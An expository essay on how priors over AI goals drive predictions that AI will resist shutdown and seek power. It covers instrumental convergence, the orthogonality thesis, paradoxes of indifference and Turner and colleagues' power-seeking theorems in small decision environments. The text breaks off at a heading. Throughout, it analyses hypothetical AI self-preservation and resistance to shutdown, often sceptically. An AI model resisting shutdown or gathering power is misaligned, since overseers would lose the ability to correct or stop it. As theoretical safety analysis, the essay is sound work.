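# Choosing a Prior over Possible AI Goals

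## What a prior over goals is and what it is used for

A prior over AI goals is a probability distribution over the goals an AI might have, which a forecaster adopts before seeing evidence about the particular system. Researchers use such priors to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet, or whose goals nobody knows how to determine. The best-known such prediction is that a capable enough AI would resist shutdown almost whatever its goal, and many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic depend on it. The subject draws on both AI safety research and the philosophy of probability, where people have long argued about what someone who knows nothing about a question should believe.

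### Goals as numbers

In this literature, a goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on their likely outcomes. To calculate with goals, researchers borrow the utility function from economics, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. A chess program might assign 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. One utility function covers everything the agent values, including how much of one thing it would give up for another, so a program that values both winning and its opponent's enjoyment of the game still has only one utility function.

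Actions seldom guarantee an outcome, so an agent has to compare gambles. The standard way is to compare their expected utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given the action. For the chess program, a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A sharp attack that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A quiet line that wins 10% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected utility of 0.55, so the program attacks.

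People disagree about whether real AI systems would choose like this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that advanced ones would come to do so. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove flaws such as circular preferences. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments but still assumes that agents choose this way, as the usual account of what it is to be good at pursuing one's ends. That account leaves open which ends those are.

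Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, keeps its books differently. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, and the agent's aim is to make a discounted sum of those numbers large:

r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and a reward that comes twenty steps later counts for about an eighth as much. This is a narrower picture of a goal than a utility function over final outcomes. For instance, the goal of visiting every room of a house exactly once can't be split into separate rewards for each moment unless each state also records where the agent has been. The reward function in these models represents the agent's goal, which in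 a trained system may differ from the reward its developers used in training.

### The common form of the predictions

A forecaster who does not know an agent's goal can still predict its behaviour by averaging over the goals it might have:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

The sum is over all the goals under consideration. P(goal) is the prior, and P(behaviour | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would show that behaviour. If the possible goals form a continuum, as when utilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum.

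*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the formula in terms of reward functions. Its agents always act optimally, so apart from ties, each reward function either makes an action certain or rules it out. The probability of an action is then the share of the prior on reward functions that favour it. In a small environment where the agent can go left or right, a prior with all its weight on one reward function gives a probability of 1 for going left, while a prior with all its weight on a different one gives 0.

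In a smaller example, an agent can switch itself off now, or stay on and then choose between two outcomes, A and B. It takes whichever of the three outcomes (off, A or B) has the highest utility. Suppose the forecaster has no idea what the agent wants, and so considers any assignment of utilities exactly as probable as the same utilities rearranged among the outcomes. Tarsney calls a distribution with this property symmetric. If ties have probability zero, the six possible rankings of off, A and B each have probability 1/6. Off ranks first in two of them, so the agent switches off with probability 1/3 and stays on with probability 2/3.

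With n outcomes on the staying-on side, the same reasoning gives switching off a probability of 1/(n+1), because exactly one of the n+1 outcomes is best and, by symmetry, each is equally likely to be the best. The probability of switching off is 1/10 with nine outcomes on the staying-on side and 1/1000 with 999.

It is a little surprising how few assumptions this takes. The utilities need not follow a uniform distribution, and they need not be independent of one another. But the assumptions that remain are doing real work:

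- The agent has to control what happens after it stays on. If a coin flip decides between A and B, and the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, switching off is best half the time, not a third.
- Ties matter. Take a prior on which the agent cares only about avoiding one of the three outcomes, equally likely to be any of them. That prior is symmetric, and yet switching off is as good as anything else with probability 2/3.
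- The agent has to act on its goal. If it takes the wrong side of the switch one time in ten, the probability of switching off rises to about 0.37.
- The weights have to be symmetric. A forecaster who thinks the developers have trained hard for compliance might put 0.45 on each of the two rankings with off at the top, and would then predict a shutdown with probability 0.9.

The 1/3 also changes if someone redraws the list of outcomes, say by splitting A in two.

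### Omohundro and Bostrom

The prediction that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than the formula. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the 2008 lecture, Omohundro expected advanced AI of any design to have certain tendencies, including protecting itself and acquiring resources. The lecture's main example is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will regard unplugging as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. Omohundro applied the argument to other goals too, telling the audience, "I don't care what the goal is." He later reduced the chess argument to a single if-then sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

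Omohundro's argument doesn't use a prior. In terms of the formula, he claims that P(behaviour | goal) is close to 1 for almost every goal. If this is right, the prior hardly matters unless it concentrates on the exceptions, because a weighted average of numbers close to 1 is also close to 1. Omohundro allowed for exceptions by defining the drives as tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". A developer who tries to counteract the drives is trying to move probability onto these exceptional goals.

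His reason for expecting self-protection also differs from the one in the three-outcome example. In that example, the three outcomes are treated alike, and being off is usually not the most preferred because there are two others. The chess robot avoids being off because of what its goal is about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form and its name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) concluded that certain means, such as survival, are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" because they would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He offered this as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would do. If its designers are competent, it can be expected to pursue the goal they chose. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it can be expected to have motives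 similar to that human's. Either kind of knowledge would concentrate the prior on a few goals. Instrumental convergence is meant for cases where the forecaster lacks such knowledge and knows "virtually nothing" about the final goals.

A wide range of goals is not enough to justify the word "likely", because a wide range can still have little probability. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's sentence into a claim about what would help agents reach their goals and a claim about what agents will do, and denies that the second can be safely inferred from the first. His example is that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same point about self-preservation.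 Showing that it serves one of an agent's goals does not show that it serves the whole set, which might include respect for what humans want.

This is a good objection to loose versions of the argument. It has less force against the formula if "goal" means the complete utility function, including all its trade-offs, as it does in Tarsney's framework. An agent that would rather be off than override a human instruction then has a different goal, one for which P(resists shutdown | goal) is low. The disagreement becomes one about how much probability the prior should give to such utility functions.

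### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom's paper contains a second thesis, the orthogonality thesis, that people often take for an answer to that question. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

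The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice. The name has probably caused confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, you could infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. The argument for possibility doesn't support this stronger claim, because goals can all be possible without being equally likely.

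The orthogonality thesis does not specify P(goal) in the formula. It does not even guarantee that every goal gets some probability, so Tarsney has to add a separate condition that no region of the space of utility functions has probability zero. The thesis does rule out the argument that all the probability belongs on good goals because a sufficiently intelligent system would be bound to have them. Bostrom's remark that an AI with a simple goal such as sand-counting would be easier to build than one with human-like values does bear on probabilities, but it is a separate claim that needs its own support.

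### Whose probabilities?

People use "prior over goals" to mean at least three different things, and a probability that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

A prior over goals may describe a forecaster's uncertainty. The agent has a definite goal, but the forecaster doesn't know which one, and the 1/3 in the switch-off example reflects that uncertainty. Turner and colleagues introduce their distributions this way, as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function".

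A prior over goals may instead describe what training does. Suppose a developer runs the same training process a thousand times with different random starting points, and 900 of the resulting agents prefer to switch off. The training-induced distribution then puts 0.9 on that preference, whatever anyone believed beforehand. A forecaster who learned this figure should adopt it for the next run. Before learning it, the forecaster can only average over the frequencies the process might have, and that average leaves out how strongly the agents' preferences are correlated. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 1/3 chance that the process always produces agents that prefer to switch off, and a 2/3 chance that it never does. The probability that any single agent prefers to switch off is then 1/3, and the probability that ten agents all do is also 1/3. If the ten were independent draws,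 it would be about 1 in 59,000. The single-agent probability is therefore not enough to calculate the chance that at least one of many systems will resist shutdown.

The third use of a prior is as part of the agent itself. Some designs give the agent a probability distribution over what its human wants, which it revises as it learns more. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses this use in an appendix on whose uncertainty a prior should express. It argues that a prior the designer builds into the agent is an "algorithmic component", like the rest of the agent's code. Because this prior helps produce the agent's behaviour, it makes little sense to judge the behaviour by it. To find out when a misaligned agent would cause a catastrophe, one should evaluate the agent against the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

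The appendix's prior covers the designer's true preferences and how the environment works, not the AI's goal, so it doesn't settle what a prior over AI goals should look like. The point about whose uncertainty a prior represents still applies. Even if an agent is quite sure what it wants, the people watching it may not know, and their predictions of its behaviour have to start from their own uncertainty.

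The three uses are easy to mix up, and discussion of Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem involves all three. They wrote of "our" beliefs about the reward function, but Thorstad's restatement attributes the probabilities to the agent. Later in the same paper, he reads their claim about "most" reward functions as a claim about training: if the design or training environment had been slightly different, the agent could easily have ended up with its values shuffled among the outcomes. He calls this the most natural reading and says its truth is hard to assess. Turner and colleagues' "most" counts every reshuffling of a reward function once, and they had themselves noted that some reshufflings may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

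## Why equal probability for every goal does not settle the matter

In the switch-off example, the forecaster gave each of the six rankings of outcomes the same probability. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. For goals in general, the rule does not spare the forecaster from choosing a prior, because which probabilities count as equal depends on how the forecaster describes the goals. Philosophers and statisticians have tried for more than a century to find a rule for choosing the description, and they still do not agree on one.

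### The case for indifference

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a short argument for the principle. Suppose probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim. A person with no reason to favour either of two claims has as much reason to believe one as the other, so the two claims are equally probable. Huemer thinks this is close to true by definition, as long as reasons come in amounts.

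The principle has also had some successes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, its best-known modern defender, gives an example in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). James Clerk Maxwell worked out the viscosity of a gas by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible. He had no data on how molecules are arranged, and his prediction of how viscosity depends on density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments later confirmed it.

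*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two principles that are both called the principle of indifference. The stronger one requires a person without evidence to give the same probability to every possibility they recognise. The weaker one requires equal probability only for claims that the evidence supports equally, and leaves open whether all possibilities are equally supported when there is no evidence. Only the stronger principle would require a forecaster with no evidence to give the same probability to the goals "wants to count sand" and "wants what its users want".

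### Chords and cubes

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. There are at least three ways to be indifferent about where the chord falls:

- If every distance between the midpoint and the centre is equally likely, from zero up to a full radius, the probability is 1/2.
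- If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the chord is longer when the free end lands in the middle third, so the probability is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, it has to land in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) gives a simpler case in *Indifference*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³. If every face area is equally likely, the probability is therefore 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Probabilities that are equal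 under one description of the possibilities can be unequal under another, which is called parametrization dependence.

Shackel explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* why this happens so easily with continuous quantities. We can give each of a die's six faces a probability of 1/6, but a continuum has too many members for that, so we have to give equal probability to *sets* of equal size. This requires choosing a way to measure size, and ignorance does not determine which one to choose. Utilities form a continuum, so a prior over utility functions needs such a measure too.

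The philosopher Roger White defended the principle of indifference against this kind of example in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). His argument also applies to the cube factory. Suppose the evidence supports "edge up to 1 cm" and "edge over 1 cm" equally, and also supports each of four bands of face area equally (0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 cm²). An edge up to 1 cm is equivalent to a face in the first band, and an edge over 1 cm is equivalent to a face in one of the other three. So the evidence supports the second band as much as the first, and the first as much as the last three combined. It therefore supports the second band alone as much as the second, third and fourth combined, which is absurd. Since this derivation does not use probabilities, White concluded that the mistake lies in the judgements of equal support and not in the principle of indifference.

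White's defence is clever, and I think it shifts some of the blame away from the principle. But the chain of comparisons works only if "no more reason for one than the other" always means "equal reason for both". If the evidence gives no way to compare lengths with areas, the chain fails, and having no preference no longer implies equal probabilities. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that the defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it offers a forecaster little help, because it saves the principle by allowing that people can be wrong about which possibilities their evidence supports equally.

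### How willing is the agent to gamble?

The same thing happens with goals. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so we can assign 0 to the outcome an agent likes least and 1 to the outcome it likes best. The status quo then has some utility m in between. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 1/2, so the agent accepts it if m is below 1/2.

A forecaster who knows nothing about m might treat all its values as equally likely, which gives a 50% probability that the agent gambles. If all values of m² are equally likely instead, the probability is 25%, because m is below 1/2 exactly when m² is below 1/4. If all values of √m are equally likely, it is about 71%, because the square root of 1/2 is about 0.71.

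The disagreement is proportionally larger for long shots. An agent accepts a gamble with success chance p whenever m is below p, which gives these probabilities of accepting:

| Equally likely values of | 10% chance of success | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| m² | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| m | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| √m | 32% | 71% | 95% |

If the gamble is an attempt to seize control that would probably fail, the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than thirty.

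Unlike its square or square root, m has a direct meaning as the chance of success at which the agent no longer cares whether it gambles. But the ratio of loss to gain is also a natural way to describe the agent's attitude. An agent that gives up the status quo stands to lose m and to gain 1 − m, so this ratio is m/(1 − m). To keep the ratio finite, suppose m lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The ratio then lies between 1/9 and 9, and the agent accepts the even gamble if the ratio is below 1. If every value of the ratio is equally likely, the agent accepts with probability 10%. If every value of the inverse ratio, gain to loss, is equally likely, it accepts with probability 90%. Richard von Mises's puzzle about a glass of wine and water shows the same conflict between treating every fraction of water as equally likely and treating every ratio of water to wine as equally likely.

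This problem does not affect predictions that depend only on how the agent ranks outcomes. Squaring utilities that lie between 0 and 1 changes the gaps between outcomes but not their order, so the agent in the switch-off example still switches off with probability 1/3. The same is true of any increasing rescaling applied to every outcome alike. The sizes of the utilities do matter in the variant where a coin flip decides between A and B. Switching off was best 50% of the time with uniform utilities, but it is best 53% of the time if the squares of the utilities are uniform and 46% if the square roots are.

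How much protection this gives depends on what is being predicted. If an agent can stay on simply by choosing to, its ranking of the outcomes is enough to predict its choice. If its resistance might fail, or it is unsure what will happen if it stays on, it faces a gamble, and the sizes of the rewards matter too. They also matter when rewards are summed over time. Rescaling is also irrelevant to whether the six rankings should have had equal probability in the first place.

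### Jaynes's symmetries

Jaynes agreed that indifference between events is unreliable and proposed indifference between *problems* instead. Two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Those probabilities should therefore stay the same when details that the problem doesn't specify change. These changes form the transformation group that gives the method its name.

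Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on either. Suppose someone tosses long straws onto the floor, and two observers look at slightly different circles drawn there. If the straws cross one circle at points spread evenly around its circumference, they will not do so on a smaller circle inside it, which rules out the answer 1/3. If the midpoints of the chords they form are spread evenly over one disc, they will not be spread evenly over a disc shifted slightly to the side, which rules out 1/4 and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

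Jaynes explained the fit by arguing that any other distribution would have to differ from circle to circle, and that a person too clumsy to be sure of hitting the circle is surely too clumsy to produce such differences consistently. He accepted that a precise enough machine could toss straws to give any distribution one liked. AI training has more in common with that machine, because developers are trying to produce particular goals, even if they do so imprecisely.

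There is also a dispute about whether the symmetries single out one answer even for chords. Drory (2015) argues that they translate into different mathematical requirements depending on how one imagines selecting the chords, and that they can produce any of Bertrand's three answers.

For a positive quantity whose unit is arbitrary, the method gives equal probability to equal ratios, so that 1 to 2 is as likely as 2 to 4. Van Fraassen shows that this gives consistent answers for the cube factory, at least for ranges that exclude zero. If an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is under 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 63%, whether one calculates with lengths or areas. But the answers for wine and water still conflict. If the glass is between 10% and 90% water, the probability that it is at least half water is 27% when one applies the method to the fraction of water and 50% when one applies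 it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that this problem may have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy them all.

To apply the method to goals, one has to say which changes of description should leave beliefs about an agent's goals unchanged. Changes to the zero and unit of utility are an easy case, since both are arbitrary. But setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 already fixes both, and m can still have any distribution.

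Reversing all of the agent's preferences gives a more useful symmetry. If a forecaster knows no more about what the agent wants than about what it wants to avoid, the reversed problem is equivalent to the original. Reversal turns m into 1 − m, so the prior must be symmetric around 1/2, and the forecaster must assign a 50% probability to the agent accepting an even gamble. This rules out the priors that are uniform in m² or √m.

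The symmetry still allows many other priors. If m is nearly always close to 1/2, the agent will almost certainly accept a gamble with a 60% chance of success. If m is nearly always close to 0 or 1, with equal probability, the agent will accept with a probability of about 50%. Both priors are balanced, and for any gamble with better than even odds, the symmetry allows every probability of acceptance from 50% to 100%.

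Adding more symmetries to close the gap soon leads to a contradiction. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) considers a quantity x about which someone knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. He uses redescriptions that undo themselves when applied twice, because neither description then has a feature that the other lacks. (Changing minutes to seconds is less safe, in his view, because the person using minutes and the person using seconds both know whose numbers are sixty times larger.) One such redescription replaces x with 1 − x, and a prior unchanged by it has half its probability below 0.5. Another replaces x with 1 − √(2x − x²), and a prior unchanged by it has half its probability below about 0.29. A prior unchanged by both therefore has no probability between 0.29 and 0.5. Other redescriptions of this kind rule out probability in the same way around every other point, so none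 is left anywhere.

A defender of Jaynes can reply that beliefs about goals need not respect the second redescription, because it means nothing for utilities. It does not correspond to reversing an agent's preferences or to relabelling its options. This reply seems right, but it relies on knowing what m stands for, which Norton's person does not know.

### Entropy and information

Jaynes's other principle, maximum entropy, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. The entropy of a distribution over a finite list is −Σ p log p, which is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. If one knows nothing about six rankings, the principle gives each a probability of 1/6.

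For a continuous quantity such as m, the corresponding formula compares the prior's density p with a base measure b:

−∫ p(m) log( p(m) / b(m) ) dm

With no other information, the maximum is at p = b, so the rule returns the base measure the forecaster put in. Someone who starts from evenly spread values of m² therefore still gets 25% for the even gamble.

The choice of base matters less once the forecaster has some information. Suppose the forecaster knows that the average of m is 2/3. Maximum entropy then gives a probability of between 25% and 26% for accepting the even gamble, whether the base is uniform in m², m or √m. For a gamble with a 10% chance of success, the probabilities still differ, at about 1%, 3% and 6% respectively.

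The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that does give the same prior under every parametrization. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to the unknown quantity:

p(m) ∝ √I(m), where I(m) = E[ (d/dm log P(data | m))² ]

Jeffreys's rule gives the same probabilities whether a goal is described by m or m², because the Fisher information I changes to compensate. But I is calculated from P(data | m), so the rule is undefined until someone specifies what data a goal generates.

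Jeffreys's rule breaks down for an agent that never errs, because the agent switches from refusal to acceptance as the chance of success passes m, and the derivative the rule needs does not exist there. Suppose instead that the agent is slightly unreliable and accepts a gamble with success chance p with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − m))). It then accepts 88% of the time when p is 0.2 above m. The rule puts the most density near m = p, where the agent's choice is most informative about m. If the forecaster plans to offer an even gamble, the prior probability that m is below 1/2 is 50%. It is 12% if the planned gamble has a 90% chance of success, and 88% if it has a 10% chance. A prior over what an AI wants should not depend on which gamble the forecaster plans to offer it.

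Reference priors, a later development, have the same limitation. Statisticians choose them so that the data are expected to change the prior as much as possible, which also requires a model of the data. Even in ordinary statistics, the search for priors of this general kind has had mixed results. Philip Dawid, whom van Fraassen quotes, found that the search gives several answers in some problems and no unobjectionable answer in others.

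### Which description explains the others?

Huemer proposes applying indifference only at the most basic level of explanation. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if indifference is applied to the lamp and 1/3 if it is applied to the marble's color. Huemer's answer is 1/3, because the marble's color explains the state of the lamp. In another example, a car covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if every duration is equally likely and 2/3 if every speed is. Huemer chooses 2/3, because the speed causes the duration.

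These verdicts are plausible, but they rely on knowing which quantities explain which others. Smithson says in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that it is not obvious how the rule applies to the cube factory. Indifference about length would make sense if the factory's machine cuts edges to a set length, and indifference about volume would make sense if it pours a set amount of molten iron. Someone who knew which machine the factory had would have little need for a principle meant for people who lack such knowledge.

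Applied to AI, Huemer's rule would spread probability evenly over whatever produces goals, such as the numerical settings of a trained network, rather than over the goals themselves. The prior would also depend on what a utility function is. If an AI computes something like a score for each outcome and chooses accordingly, the scores explain the choices, so the rule would apply indifference to the scores. If the utility function is only an observer's summary of the AI's choices, the rule would apply indifference to the choices instead.

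Huemer's own paper raises a parallel question about whether laws of nature explain events or only summarise them, and the answer makes a large difference to the probabilities. Suppose an unfamiliar process can produce A or B, and has produced A 98 times in a row. If an underlying chance explains the results, and we treat every value of that chance as equally likely, the probability of another A is 99%. If chances only summarise results, and we treat every sequence of results as equally likely, the probability of another A stays at 50% however many times A has occurred.

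Huemer accepts that the rule leaves some cases unresolved and that people often do not know the most basic level. He suggests using the most basic level one is aware of and revising the prior when a deeper one is discovered. For AI goals, the prior would then change with each advance in understanding how networks work. That may be reasonable, but it means ignorance alone could not determine the prior.

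### Norton and the subjective Bayesians

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from the paradoxes. He keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the assumption that ignorance can be represented by a probability distribution. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a claim should not change their degree of belief on learning that they had mixed it up with its negation. He combines this with the rule that a claim never has less support than any claim that entails it. Together, these imply that every claim that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same "ignorance" degree of belief.

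This removes the prediction in the switch-off example. "The agent switches off" and "the agent stays on" have the same degree, whether staying on leads to two outcomes or 999. A forecaster in this state can still predict behaviour that follows from every goal the agent might have, but cannot predict behaviour on the ground that most goals lead to it.

Huemer has a strong reply to anyone who refuses to assign probabilities before seeing evidence. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is normally the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. If neither of those has a value at the start, the result has no value either, and no amount of evidence could make a theory probable. This objection applies less to Norton than it may seem, because he allows equal probabilities when someone knows enough to pick the right way of dividing up the possibilities.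 People who forecast AI behaviour know some things, such as who builds these systems and roughly how, and on Norton's view any probabilities they use have to come from that knowledge. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) discusses attempts to keep indifference consistent by representing ignorance with a set of distributions.

Subjective Bayesians, such as the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, give up the search for a privileged prior. They ask only that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and change properly with evidence. By that standard, the forecasters' answers of 25%, 50% and 71% for the even gamble are all acceptable. So is near certainty that an AI will share its users' goals, or that it won't. But nobody can then present their prior as the default that others have to argue against.

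Shared evidence can narrow the disagreement between the three forecasters. Suppose they watch an agent that never errs refuse a gamble with a 30% chance of success and accept one with a 70% chance. They now know that m is between 0.3 and 0.7, and their probabilities for the even gamble move from 25%, 50% and 71% to 40%, 50% and 55%. But Huemer points out that the theorems about such convergence exclude some priors from the start and guarantee no particular level of agreement after any finite amount of data. Forecasters also cannot observe the choices of an AI that nobody has built yet.

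## See what follows from symmetry alone

A forecaster who can't justify any single prior can look for predictions that hold for a family of priors. One natural family is the symmetric priors, which favour no outcome. Barring ties, they all give the 1/3 in the switch-off example. Turner and colleagues extend the approach to agents that act over many steps, and Tarsney extends it to agents that choose among gambles. Both prove that such agents tend to prefer some forms of power, and Tarsney also proves that symmetry leaves many choices unpredictable.

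### Eight states and a shutdown button

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. They leave out the reward function because they want to hold the environment fixed and ask what agents with different rewards would do in it.

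Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, go left or go right:

- Shutdown is permanent.
- Going left takes the agent to a hall and then to two rooms, L1 and L2. It can stay in L1 for as long as it likes, but from L2 it has to go back to L1 on the next step.
- Going right takes it to another hall with two rooms, R1 and R2. It can stay in either one or move between them.

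The agent can't return to the start or cross from one side to the other.

A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that begins in L1 and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between the rooms, it makes about 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. The value of a policy is then a simple sum:

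value = Σ (discounted visits to s) × r(s)

The sum runs over all states s. The environment determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function determines which of them is best. We can therefore compare the options in two places without assuming anything about the agent's goal. The right side has a copy of every option on the left, with different room names, and it also lets the agent stay in the second room.

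### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s) − r(s) ]

V(s) is the value of the best policy from s, and E is the average over the prior. The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

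Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets one state's reward forever, so the power of that state is 1/2. From R1, it can stay forever in the better of two rooms, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. L1 falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because when L2 is good, the agent can collect its reward only on every other step.

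These numbers depend on the prior. If the forecaster is sure that the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state in the environment.

An action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal, either. Turner and colleagues give an example with independent uniform rewards, in the limit as γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Power measures how well the agent could do on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it beats the alternative.

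The definition also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. By this definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to agents that do not choose optimally.

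### A vote among rearranged goals

To avoid relying on one prior, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. Eight different rewards can be arranged in 40,320 ways. They say that "most" reward functions favour right over left if, for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They apply the same definition to priors by rearranging the rewards in every reward function at once.

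If left is strictly better than right under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the two halls, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2 makes right strictly better. After the swap, the right side offers at least what the left side offered before, and the left side offers at most what the right side offered before. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left.

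Some arrangements that favour right have no such partner. If L2 and R2 have a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the agent goes right, because it can stay in R2 but not in L2. Swapping the two sides leaves these rewards unchanged. For some reward functions, more arrangements therefore favour right than left. The result holds at every discount rate, and similar reasoning shows that R1 has more power than L1 on most priors.

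Rearranging the rewards leaves a symmetric prior unchanged, so there is only one prior to count. The theorem then reduces to the claim that, under that prior, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left.

However, two claims can each hold for most arrangements of a prior without both holding for most of them. Suppose R1 has more power than L1 on 60% of the arrangements, and L1 has more power than shutdown on 60%. Both might hold on only 20%, so it doesn't follow that most arrangements rank R1 above L1 and L1 above shutdown.

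### Shutdown and impatient agents

Proving that agents tend to avoid shutdown is harder. Shutdown takes effect on the next step, but an agent heading for R1 has to pass through a hall first, so no relabelling of states turns the visit distribution for shutdown into the one for R1.

Turner and colleagues get around this by considering agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, so the hall no longer matters. They prove that most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than any given state in which the agent could stay forever, provided there are enough alternatives. An agent that shuts down can't go anywhere else, so it has to avoid shutdown to reach those alternatives. They use the same approach to show that most reward functions on the states of Pac-Man favour not dying immediately, though few of those functions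 resemble the game's score.

In the eight-state environment, the probability of shutdown is between 20% and 25% under every symmetric prior that gives ties probability zero. Shutdown is the best place to end up only if its reward is the highest of the four states where the agent can stay, and the probability of that is 1/4. It is certain to be best if its reward is also higher than L2's, and the probability that its reward is the highest of all five is 1/5. With independent uniform rewards, the probability of shutdown is about 23.5%.

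This result is not specific to being switched off. Turner and colleagues point out that the same theorem implies a robot tends not to end up idling at one particular spot in the middle of a room. The prediction depends on how many other states the robot could end up in, and Thorstad exploits this by imagining a shutdown that leads into a large network of harmless states.

For impatient agents, the prediction can fail. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the eight states have rewards of −1, −10, −100 and so on down to −10,000,000, assigned at random, which makes the prior symmetric. An agent that shuts down stays in one state, while an agent that goes left or right passes through a hall and then needs somewhere to stay. With rewards this unequal, the worst state on a route outweighs everything else on it. Shutting down is therefore optimal more often than going left. It is optimal for 29 of every 60 assignments,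 or 48%, compared with 25% for an agent that maximises average reward.

Thorstad restates the shutdown result as holding at every discount rate, but this example shows that it does not. The symmetry assumption allows the rewards in the example, even though they are extreme.

### Tarsney's random agents

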